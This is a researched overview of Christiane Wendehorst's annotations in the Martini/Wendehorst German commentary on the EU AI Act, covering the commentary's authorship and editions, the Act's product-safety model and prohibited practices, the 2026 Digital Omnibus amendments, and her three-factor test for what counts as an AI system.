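# Christiane Wendehorst and the Martini/Wendehorst commentary on the EU AI Act

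## What is the Martini/Wendehorst commentary, and which parts did Wendehorst write?

The Martini/Wendehorst commentary is a German-language reference book on the European Union's AI Act. The Munich publisher C.H. Beck published it in September 2024 as *KI-VO*, the German abbreviation for the Act, and released a second edition in December 2025. Its editors, Mario Martini and Christiane Wendehorst, are law professors in Speyer and Vienna, and both also wrote parts of it. The book explains the Act article by article and names the author of each explanation. Wendehorst wrote about most of the opening provisions, which cover the Act's purpose, its definitions and the uses of AI it forbids. Much of the rest of the Act depends on these provisions.

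### The law and its timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* (Wendehorst, 2024), published in the Austrian interior ministry's SIAK-Journal, takes the Act's aims from Article 1: to improve the internal market, to promote human-centred and trustworthy AI, and to ensure strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as GPT-5), or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own responsibility for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For example, when a hospital buys a diagnostic program from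 a firm that sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Their duties depend on the risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most other AI almost unregulated.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original schedule, nearly all of it would have applied by 2 August 2026, and the last high-risk rules a year later. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (procedure 2025/0359 COD), which the European Commission proposed in 2025, has changed that schedule. The European Parliament (2026) noted that its position of 16 June 2026 corresponds to the final act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into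 Force* (2026). According to its preamble, the schedule changed because the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems need to comply were not ready, and neither were the national arrangements for supervision and for assessing conformity.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
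|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
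| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses that Annex III lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices |

The Annex III rules were delayed by sixteen months and the product rules by twelve. Both editions of the commentary came out before this change, so readers need to account for the delays.

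### What a commentary does

Lawyers in Germany and Austria usually read a statute alongside a commentary, a book that goes through the statute article by article and explains each one's wording, history, purpose and connections to other law. Where the statute is unclear, the commentary's author takes a position and gives reasons. Judges, practising lawyers, civil servants and academics all use commentaries, and academics also dispute these positions in footnotes.

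The paragraphs carry margin numbers (*Randnummer*, Rn., in Germany; *Randziffer*, Rz., in Austria), which lawyers cite together with the author's name. For example, a footnote in *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz* (2026), a paper for company lawyers by Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues, reads "Wendehorst, in: Martini/Wendehorst, KI-VO, 2026, Art. 3 Rn. 84". This refers to paragraph 84 of Wendehorst's notes on Article 3 in the second edition, which the paper dates to 2026. The paper cites it for the point that when employees operate an AI system that their company has put to use, the company is the deployer. An opinion in a commentary belongs to the person who signed the notes on that article, not to the editors.

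No court or authority has to follow a commentary. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what an EU regulation means, and a commentator's influence depends on their reasoning and reputation. Commentators disagree, for example, about Article 4, which originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI knowledgeably and to see its risks. Wendehorst attributes to the article an *Appellcharakter*, the character of an appeal. Ruttloff and colleagues adopt her word but note that Rappenglück and Vonthien take the opposite view because the article requires companies to "take measures".

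With a new statute, though, there may be little else to rely on. In March 2026, Ruttloff and colleagues considered another question about Article 4, whether it also covers providers of AI models. They found neither settled case law nor official guidelines, so they worked through the arguments in the commentaries. An early commentary has its best chance of shaping a law before courts have ruled on it.

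### The editors and the first edition

Wendehorst is a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and deputy head of its institute for innovation and digitalisation in law. In 2020, before there was a draft Act, she and a co-author, Schneider, answered the Commission's consultation on its AI white paper and distinguished "physical" from "social" risks of AI. By Wendehorst's own account, the Commission's proposal for the Act later adopted this as a distinction between safety risks and risks to fundamental rights. Martini is an administrative lawyer at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer, which the University of Vienna's record for Wendehorst and Martini's *KI-VO* (2024) names as the outside institution. The pairing suits the Act because its enforcement by public authorities falls in Martini's field, while liability for harm caused by AI systems falls largely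 in Wendehorst's.

The first edition of Martini and Wendehorst's *KI-VO* (2024) appeared on 20 September 2024, ten weeks after the Act's publication in the EU's Official Journal, so the authors must have written much of it while the Act was still in draft. It has 1,178 pages, plus 22 of front matter. Beck, the publisher, advertises it as a full explanation of every provision, both scholarly and practical, with many examples and attention to related laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Beck's intended readers are practising lawyers, especially in IT and data protection, as well as judges, officials, data protection officers, company lawyers, compliance officers and NGOs.

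Sixteen people wrote the commentary. Besides the two editors, they are Clemens Bernsteiner, Jonas Botta, Nadja Braun Binder, Catherine Egli, Iris Eisenberger, Simon Gerdemann, Susanne Lilian Gössl, Sarah Hartmann, Michael Kolain, Paul Nemitz, David Roth-Isigkeit, Hannah Ruschemeier, Thomas Rainer Schmitt and Maren Wöbbeking.

### Who wrote what

The publisher's description lists the contributors but doesn't match them to articles of the Act. Citations supply some of this information, because German and Austrian footnotes name who wrote the cited passage. In her SIAK article, the most useful source here, Wendehorst refers readers to her own notes on Articles 1, 3 and 5 and to colleagues' notes on several others. Ruttloff and colleagues also cite her for Article 4, in both editions, and for Article 51.

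| Article | Subject | Author | Pages in first edition | Who cites it so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subject matter and aims | Wendehorst | 36 | Wendehorst |
| 2 | Scope | not established | 37 | – |
| 3 | Definitions | Wendehorst | 94 | Wendehorst; Ruttloff and colleagues |
| 4 | AI literacy | Wendehorst | 6 | Ruttloff and colleagues |
| 5 | Prohibited practices | Wendehorst | 47 | Wendehorst |
| 6 | Classification as high-risk | Ruschemeier | 30 | Wendehorst |
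| 7 | Changes to the high-risk list | Ruschemeier | 14 | Wendehorst |
| 26 | Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | Eisenberger | 14 | Wendehorst |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Eisenberger | 14 | Wendehorst |
| 51 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Bernsteiner and Schmitt | 10 | Ruttloff and colleagues (second edition) |
| 96 | Commission guidelines | Hartmann | 3 | Wendehorst |

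The annotations that Wendehorst certainly wrote cover four articles and fill about 183 pages, roughly a sixth of all the annotations. More than half of those pages are on Article 3, which defines the Act's terms. One of these is "AI system", which determines whether the Act applies to a piece of software. The page counts are also a fair guide to which articles are difficult. The annotations to Article 4, which is a single sentence, take up six pages.

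Her notes on Article 1 cover much more than that short provision would suggest. Going by the margin numbers in the SIAK article, they discuss the Act's legislative history (from Rz. 22), its aims (from Rz. 39) and the few rights it gives to individuals (Rz. 61). Her background as a civil lawyer shows in the notes that follow on compensation for damage, a subject the Act leaves to other laws. These cover the EU's new Product Liability Directive (from Rz. 95) and the proposed AI Liability Directive (from Rz. 109). The margin numbers could differ slightly in the printed book, because the second note in the SIAK article still describes the commentary as forthcoming, so Wendehorst may have taken them from proofs.

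It is unclear who wrote the notes on Article 2, which sets out whom and what the Act covers and exempts national security. Wendehorst discusses that exemption at length in the SIAK article, but supports her reading with judgments of the Court of Justice and commentaries on other laws, mainly the GDPR. She cites no notes on Article 2 from her own book, though she freely cites her notes on Articles 1, 3 and 5. This is weak evidence that she did not write the notes on Article 2.

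The publisher advertises a concise introduction "durch die Herausgebenden" (by the editors), but nothing shows how the two editors divided the work. The first edition's table of contents has no chapter called an introduction. It goes from a short foreword and the usual lists to the Act's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) and then to Article 1. The advertisement may refer to the foreword or to the notes on Article 1, which serve much of the purpose of an introduction. If it refers to the notes, Wendehorst wrote at least a large part of the introduction.

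### The second edition and the English version

The second edition of Martini and Wendehorst's *KI-VO* had to cover fifteen months of new material. In spring and summer 2025 the Commission published guidelines, codes of practice and other aids on the concept of an AI system, AI literacy, prohibited practices, general-purpose AI models and penalties. The first three subjects correspond to Articles 3, 4 and 5, so Wendehorst must have had much of the revising to do. In the SIAK article she had written that it would become clear which IT applications the Act covers only once the Commission issued its guidelines, and she could respond to those guidelines in the second edition.

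The new edition also covers the German ministry's draft law to implement the Act and the literature published since the first edition. As an EU regulation, the Act applies without national legislation, but member states still have to settle matters such as the procedure for fines. Ruttloff and colleagues report that the federal government presented its own draft in February 2026, which was too late for the book to include.

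The Digital Omnibus came later still and changed three articles that Wendehorst had annotated, so neither edition can contain notes on the new wording as enacted. In Article 3, it narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The preamble explains that an AI system fulfils a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, but not if it is meant solely for, say, convenience or better performance. Article 5 gained a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page counts it as the ninth prohibited practice.

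The Commission had wanted to free companies from the AI literacy duty in Article 4 and have itself and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. The final text keeps a duty on providers and deployers but weakens it. They must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it. The legislators explained that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. Wendehorst had read the old wording as an appeal, and the new wording is closer to one, but her notes on the old wording cannot be applied to it unchanged.

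An English version, Martini and Wendehorst's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), labelled "Brussels Commentary", was due in February 2026 at a price of about €222, but its publication is unconfirmed. According to the advance description, it updates and extends the German book, with the same article-by-article structure and attention to the GDPR. The description does not specify what was added. The listed contributors include both editors and several of the German team, among them Bernsteiner, Botta, Braun Binder and Eisenberger. If the book did appear in February, it too predates the Omnibus by five months.

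## What kind of law does Wendehorst take the AI Act to be, and what does it forbid?

In her SIAK article, Wendehorst classifies the AI Act as product safety law, the branch of EU law that also covers machines, medical devices and toys, and she calls its structure classic. She finds that it regulates very differently from the GDPR, although it attracted about as much attention and the two overlap in practice. The GDPR sets principles for handling personal data and gives people rights over it, whereas most of the AI Act concerns the requirements a product must meet before anyone sells or uses it.

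### How product safety law works

The legislator sets essential safety requirements in general terms and makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for meeting them. The product must then pass a check called conformity assessment. Depending on the product, this is done by the manufacturer or by an outside testing organisation, a "notified body" supervised by a public authority. The CE mark shows that the product conforms. Importers and dealers have duties too, and market surveillance authorities monitor the whole system.

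The statute leaves much of the technical detail to later legal acts and to harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then publishes in the Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows such a standard, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Late standards could therefore hold up the Act's high-risk rules, because providers knew, for example, that their systems had to be accurate and robust but had no agreed way of showing it.

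In the AI Act, the provider has the role of the manufacturer. The essential requirements for a high-risk system cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Wendehorst regards even the "risk-based approach", the Act's best-known feature, as an ordinary product safety technique. EU machinery law already lists high-risk machines, and medical device law sorts every device into a risk class. She thinks the familiar model helped the negotiators finish before the 2024 European elections.

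### Four departures from the model

The Act differs most from other product safety law in what it counts as a risk. Laws on machines or toys mainly protect health and physical safety. With AI, Wendehorst considers it at least as important to address discrimination, total surveillance, manipulation and harm to society as a whole, such as damage to democracy. The Act covers these as risks to fundamental rights, an approach she describes as unique in product safety law so far. She connects this wider idea of risk with the parts of the Act that have no counterpart in other product laws, including the outright bans.

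The Act also imposes duties on professional users, who had previously appeared in product safety law only as people to protect. For example, a police force that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Chapter VI, which promotes innovation through regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing, is also new to product safety law.

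The fourth departure is a small set of individual rights, which Wendehorst says "crept in" during the negotiations. People can complain to a market surveillance authority. Under Article 86, they can also ask a deployer to explain the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision that seriously affects them. She is surprised that Article 86 has no express exception for law enforcement and suspects a drafting mistake.

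Despite these departures, Wendehorst's label fits the high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act. It fits the restrictions on police use of biometrics and crime prediction less well, because they rest on the EU's power over data protection. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, as product safety law usually does.

Other scholars accept the description but doubt that the model suits the Act's aims. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warned that much of the real rule-making would pass to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, in *The EU AI Act* (2025), see a basic tension between product safety methods and the protection of fundamental rights. A standard can specify how to measure a system's error rate, but deciding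 how much unequal treatment to tolerate is a political and legal question. Wendehorst calls the model tried and tested and does not address this objection in her SIAK article, though her earlier work partly supports the critics.

### Physical and social risks

Wendehorst traces the Act's wider idea of risk to the distinction between "physical" and "social" risks that she drew in 2020, when she wrote about private uses of AI in Schneider, Clément and colleagues' *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*. Physical risks are death, injury and property damage from unsafe products, while social risks include discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and exploitation.

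Wendehorst considered physical risks traditional even where AI causes them. It makes no difference to the victim of a car accident whether the AI or the brakes failed. She thought social risks were much more specific to AI, because an unjust rule can go unnoticed in code that looks neutral and that other developers then copy and build on. Many systems pose both kinds of risk. Software that supports medical decisions, for example, can injure a patient and also change the relationship between patient and doctor.

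She therefore argued that physical risks belonged under existing product safety and liability laws, suitably updated, and that a new AI law should concentrate on social risks. The Act did not take this approach. In her view, carmakers should build cars that kill nobody, and there was less need for them to explain whom a car would hit if a collision were unavoidable. For social risks she proposed general principles, a blacklist of forbidden practices, and detailed rules only for defined high-risk uses. She took the idea of a blacklist from EU consumer law, which bans certain unfair contract terms and commercial practices. A blacklist bans what everyone wants to prevent and otherwise leaves businesses free, but she conceded that it is hard to word for subjects as vague as manipulation.

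Like her proposal, the Act has a blacklist, which is in Article 5. The high-risk list in Annex III includes three of her examples of high-risk uses (recruitment, the allocation of education places and credit scoring) but not a fourth, personalised pricing. But the Act also covers AI in physical products, so it applies duties designed for social risks to devices whose main danger is physical.

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 moved the law on machinery towards Wendehorst's 2020 advice. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the SIAK article, Wendehorst used robots as an example of products whose ordinary conformity assessment would also cover the Act's requirements, and that example now needs correcting.

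### The risk pyramid

Wendehorst arranges the Act's rules as a pyramid with six levels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) have only four categories, because they classify AI systems and leave out general-purpose models.

| Level in Wendehorst's pyramid | Example | Category in the European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
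| Prohibited practices | Building a face database by indiscriminate scraping | Unacceptable risk |
| High-risk systems | AI in a medical device | High risk |
| Systems with special transparency duties | Deepfake generators | Transparency risk |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Very large language models | – |
| Other general-purpose models | Smaller language models | – |
| All other systems | Spam filters | Minimal or no risk |

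A system is generally high-risk if it is a product that needs third-party assessment under other safety law, if it is a safety component of such a product, or if Annex III lists its use. However, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it has no real influence on the decision. Wendehorst suggests that a court's general search tool for a legal database could fall under this exception, since such research is only preparatory and some way from the judgment. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

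Wendehorst stresses that the levels of the pyramid can overlap, although the image suggests that each system belongs to only one. The high-risk rules concern the harm that a use could do, the transparency rules concern what people need to be told, and the model rules concern the underlying technology. A system that reads emotions from faces, where the Act permits it, is high-risk and also subject to a duty to inform the people it analyses. If it runs on a general-purpose model, the provider of that model has separate duties.

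### Why the Act gives no claim to damages

A person harmed by an AI system cannot sue for compensation under the Act. Wendehorst reports that the negotiations never got as far as including such a claim. The omission fits the product safety model, which relies on public authorities to keep dangerous products off the market and leaves compensation to liability law. Liability law gives the injured person two main claims. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Under national fault-based liability, the claimant usually has to prove that someone broke a duty and caused the harm by doing so.

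When Wendehorst wrote, the EU was about to reform product liability, and the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Her notes on Article 1 discuss both plans.

Only the first, the Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), became law, entering into force in December 2024. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October.

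Of the two kinds of risk Wendehorst distinguishes, physical and social, the withdrawal matters most for people harmed by the social kind. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but discrimination or a breach of privacy is not by itself enough for a claim. The withdrawn directive would have helped some of these claimants by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in certain cases. Without it, a job applicant whom a recruitment system rejects because of her origin must rely on other law, such as equality law or the GDPR.

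### What Article 5 forbids

Wendehorst divides the original Article 5 into two parts. Points (a) to (g) of its first paragraph ban certain practices as such, and she calls these bans *Per-se-Verbote*. Point (h) and paragraphs 2 to 7 deal only with police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and in her view they set conditions for this use rather than ban it.

| Point | Practice |
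|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation or deception |
| (b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
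| (g) | Inferring race, political opinions, religion and certain other traits from biometric data |
| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions |

The Commission published its non-binding guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect and after Wendehorst had written her article. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the Commission had approved only the content, and the guidelines would apply once it formally adopted them in all languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the formal adoption to July 2025.

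Wendehorst emphasises the word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction (point (d), discussed in her commentary from margin number 82 of Article 5). Police may not use AI to rate a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality. They may use it to support a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise concludes that the Act does not ban crime prediction altogether.

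The European Commission's guidelines give more detail on the many cases between these two. A system may escape the ban if it also uses other factors, but these must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a personality profile. The Commission's examples of systems likely to be illegal include one that rates children's risk of offending partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends. If a system that police use to predict individual offending escapes the ban, it is classed as high-risk.

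Wendehorst and the Commission may differ on biometric categorisation (point (g), from margin number 119). Both accept that the ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as photographs. Wendehorst also lists as permitted "the categorisation of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This closely follows the Act's wording and, read literally, gives the police a separate exemption. The Commission treats law enforcement as only one setting in which the exemption for labelling and filtering applies. Police software that guessed the religion of passers-by from their faces might therefore escape point (g) on the literal reading, but not on the Commission's. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since the literal one would exempt the authorities whose use of such software could do the most damage. Wendehorst's article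 does not argue for the wider exemption.

### A police request, step by step

Point (h) concerns the live comparison of people's faces or other bodily features with a database, at a distance and without their active involvement. Suppose that someone has abducted a child in Vienna, and the police want to search for the child's face among everyone passing through a railway station. On Wendehorst's account, this is what they need:

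1. An Austrian law that allows it. The Act gives the police no power of its own and only marks the outer limit of what a member state may permit. Austria has to specify the purposes and offences for which its police may use the technique, and regulate authorisation and supervision. It may be stricter than the Act (margin numbers 181 and 182 in the commentary).
2. A permitted purpose. Searching for a particular abduction victim is one. The police may also act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. If they were looking for the kidnapper instead, the offence would have to appear in the Act's Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in Austria.
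3. Strict necessity. The police must limit the search to the places and people that the case requires. They could not use the occasion to look for everyone on a wanted list.
4. A fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.
5. Registration of the system in an EU database.
6. Prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which Austrian law must designate.

The police must also report the use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

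In an abduction there may be no time for all this. Article 5(2) lets the police postpone the registration in an emergency but not the impact assessment, although Wendehorst's summary exempts emergencies from both. Under Article 5(3) the police may also start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the data.

Wendehorst sees point (h) as a permission with conditions rather than a ban with exceptions, and she calls it *systemwidrig*, out of line with the Act's system, that the rules are among the bans at all. The European Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum, which counts "three narrow exceptions", both describe it as a ban, but the Commission's own guidelines contain good evidence for her view. Point (h) prohibits only the use of these systems, so companies may still sell them, and where a member state permits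 their use, the high-risk rules apply as well. The rules on identifying people later from recordings, which also generally require authorisation, are in the high-risk chapter.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* also questions the Act's sharp division between live and later identification, and asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing". But for police in a country without a suitable law, the ban is complete. Whether the rule is called a ban could also matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

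### The bans added in 2026

The European Union's amending regulation added a ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5, as points (ba) and (bb). Point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Wendehorst lists both points among the outright bans, but they only partly belong there. A deployer breaks the law by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that is meant to produce the material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without significant technical modification.

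An image generator that can produce such pictures therefore stays legal if its provider has taken adequate precautions, such as training it to refuse and filtering its output. Under the preamble, whether precautions are adequate depends on the state of the art and on foreseeable misuse, much as it would under product safety law. Wendehorst had regarded outright bans as foreign to product safety law, but the newest bans use its methods. They leave the rules on compensation as they were when she wrote, and the preamble refers victims to the remedies available under national law.

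## What counts as an AI system on Wendehorst's reading?

The bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties apply to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) of the Act defines. If a program falls outside the definition, its provider and deployer have no duties under these rules, however much harm it could do. Wendehorst therefore advises Austrian authorities to settle whether a program is an AI system before they ask whether its use is forbidden or high-risk. Other definitions in Article 3 build on this one. An emotion recognition system, for example, is an AI system that serves to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. General-purpose AI models are defined separately.

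*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, uses the example of software that decides asylum claims. The Act covers the software if it infers how to decide, for instance by learning from past cases, but not if it only applies rules that people wrote, even though the applicant may receive the same refusal either way.

### The seven elements and where they come from

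The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element | Wording in the Act | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It can work to some extent without human involvement |
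| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may change by learning while in use |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Its goals may be programmed or may emerge from training |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It works out how to get from input to output |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These are examples, not a complete list |
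| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It can move a robot arm, say, or change data that other software uses |

The wording follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised in November 2023. During the negotiations, the EU institutions proposed competing definitions, as Trincado Castán (2024) recounts in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*. The Commission's 2021 draft covered software built with any technique on a list that included statistical methods. According to Recital 12, the part of the preamble that explains the definition, staying close to international work is meant to provide legal certainty, convergence between countries and wide acceptance.

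The Act did make one change to the OECD's text. Groß (2025), a data protection lawyer, compares the two in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*. The OECD's text mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a closing sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. The Act moves both into the definition itself, where they look like conditions a system must meet.

### Why the definition is unclear

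Wendehorst writes that "fast alles" (almost everything) in this definition is unclear. The SIAK article gives no reasons but refers to her notes on Article 3, from margin number 50. She had already criticised the definition in an article for the German IT law journal MMR (2024, from page 605), written with Alexander Aufreiter, Gregor Aichinger and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler. According to the abstract in the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024), the ambiguities make it almost impossible to meaningfully distinguish AI systems from similar ones.

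Wendehorst notes in the SIAK article, citing the MMR article, that high-risk systems seldom keep learning once in operation. If the Act required adaptiveness, it would therefore miss most of the systems it regulates most strictly. The word "may" prevents this, but a feature that an AI system can lack doesn't help distinguish AI from other software. The Commission also treats adaptiveness as optional, according to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*.

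Autonomy is not much more useful as a criterion. Groß thinks that "varying levels" could include a level of zero. The law firm CMS takes a stricter view in *„KI-Systeme“ i.S.d. KI-Verordnung*, where it says that a system that needs constant human involvement is not an AI system. CMS has the better argument, because the preamble describes AI systems as acting with some independence from people. But this still excludes very little, since even a pocket calculator works out its answer unaided once someone has pressed the keys. Another law firm, Linklaters, complains in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that words such as "varying" and "may" add "vagueness on top of vagueness".

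Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on inference. In *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a free German commentary, Ukrow gives inference about seven pages, and autonomy and adaptiveness two each. The Act's preamble calls inference a key characteristic of AI systems and says it goes beyond basic data processing. The preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but it includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. A medical expert system whose rules all come from doctors seems to fit both descriptions.

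Lawyers and programmers can thus reach opposite results from the same passage. In the SIAK article, Wendehorst provisionally advises assuming that the Act covers logic- and knowledge-based systems as well as machine learning. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* places a logic-based asylum system outside the Act because people defined its rules. Groß also gives the example of a heating controller that keeps comparing the actual temperature with the target and adjusting the settings. He does not regard it as AI, even though it optimises towards a goal.

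It can also be hard to say where a system begins and ends. In its 2024 submission *Praxisbeispiele/Anwendungsfälle für Leitlinien zur europäischen KI-VO*, the Deutscher Anwaltverein (German Bar Association) considers applications that combine sensors, a language model and other software. It says it is unclear whether the AI system is the whole application or only the language model.

### The three-factor approach

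In the MMR article, Wendehorst and her co-authors propose to judge software by three factors, each a matter of degree. She and Nessler then drafted an English version for the European Law Institute (ELI), an association that works to improve European law and whose scientific director is Wendehorst. The English version reached the European Commission on 11 December 2024, while the Commission was preparing its guidelines, according to ELI's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024). The wording in ELI's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) differs slightly from that in the SIAK article.

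| Factor | SIAK article | ELI webinar |
|---|---|---|
| Data and expertise | Role of data or knowledge from experience in creating and maintaining the system | Amount of data or specialist knowledge that went into development |
| Search during use | Degree of goal-directed optimisation or search when the system is in use | Extent to which new know-how arises during operation |
| Openness of the task | Discretion that remains because the task has no complete formal specification | Degree of formal indeterminacy of the outputs |

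Data and expertise concerns where a program's behaviour comes from. Software that learned to read handwriting from millions of samples scores high on this factor. Search during use distinguishes programs that look for a solution each time from those that carry out a fixed calculation. Openness of the task depends on whether anyone could define a correct answer formally in advance, which is possible for a sum but not for a good summary of a novel.

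Whether a task is open does not depend on whether the output is random. An operator can set a language model to give nearly the same answer every time, but a request for a poem still leaves open which poem is right. A random number generator produces a different output each time, although its task is fully specified. Groß conflates the two when he asks, under this factor, whether the same input can lead to different outputs. The SIAK wording avoids this confusion better than the ELI's because it refers to the task.

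Neither the SIAK article nor the ELI's account of the webinar gives a threshold for any factor or a formula for combining them. Groß, who bases his account on the MMR article, describes the factors as fundamentally independent. He classifies ChatGPT as an AI system because it scores high on all three, and a booking system with fixed business rules as ordinary software because it has none of them to a relevant extent. For everything in between, he recommends assessing each case individually.

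### Four programs

The ratings below marked "Groß" are his, and the others come from applying the SIAK article's wording to the program. Wendehorst and her co-authors did not make any of these ratings.

| Program | Data and expertise | Search during use | Openness of the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator with fixed rates | Low | None | None (Groß) | Not an AI system |
| Route planner with a stored map | Low | High (Groß: low) | None | Probably not an AI system |
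| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | High | Low | Medium | Probably an AI system |
| Large language model such as ChatGPT | High (Groß) | Medium (Groß: high) | High (Groß) | AI system (Groß) |

The tax calculator is an easy case only if it is simple. Groß's article treats explicit rules as a sign that software is not AI, but the *AI system classification tool* on his firm's website counts encoded expert rules towards the data and expertise factor. The tool is closer to Wendehorst's wording, which includes knowledge from experience. Tax rates come from a statute, so a program that only applies them still scores low. A program that also contained tax advisers' rules of thumb about which deductions a tax office is likely to accept would score higher, and its task would be more open.

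Groß gives a low rating for search to a planner that always finds the shortest route on a stored map, and a high one to a planner that reacts to traffic jams. This distinction is doubtful on the SIAK wording, because finding the shortest route between two addresses is a goal-directed search with or without current traffic data. The stored-map planner is probably still ordinary software, since "shortest" has an exact meaning and the program did not learn its method from data. But someone who thought a high score on one factor was enough would disagree, and the lack of a published rule for combining the factors matters most in cases like this.

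The spam filter learned from emails that people had labelled, and no formal definition settles which messages are unwanted. But when a new email arrives, the filter normally just calculates a score. A language model's rating for search depends on the product. A basic model produces its answer piece by piece without changing what it learned in training, while some newer products try out several lines of reasoning before they answer. The other two factors are so strong that the classification doesn't depend on the search rating.

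### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. It kept the seven elements instead of adopting the three factors. Its main idea is that a system has a building phase and a use phase, and that an element need not be present in both. A spam filter that stopped learning before its release can still be an AI system, because it learned its method from data during the building phase. The three-factor approach also considers both phases, with data and expertise belonging mainly to the building phase and search to the use phase.

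The Commission also names four groups of software that may fall outside the definition, even though they "infer in a narrow manner" (quoted in the Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*, 2025), because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

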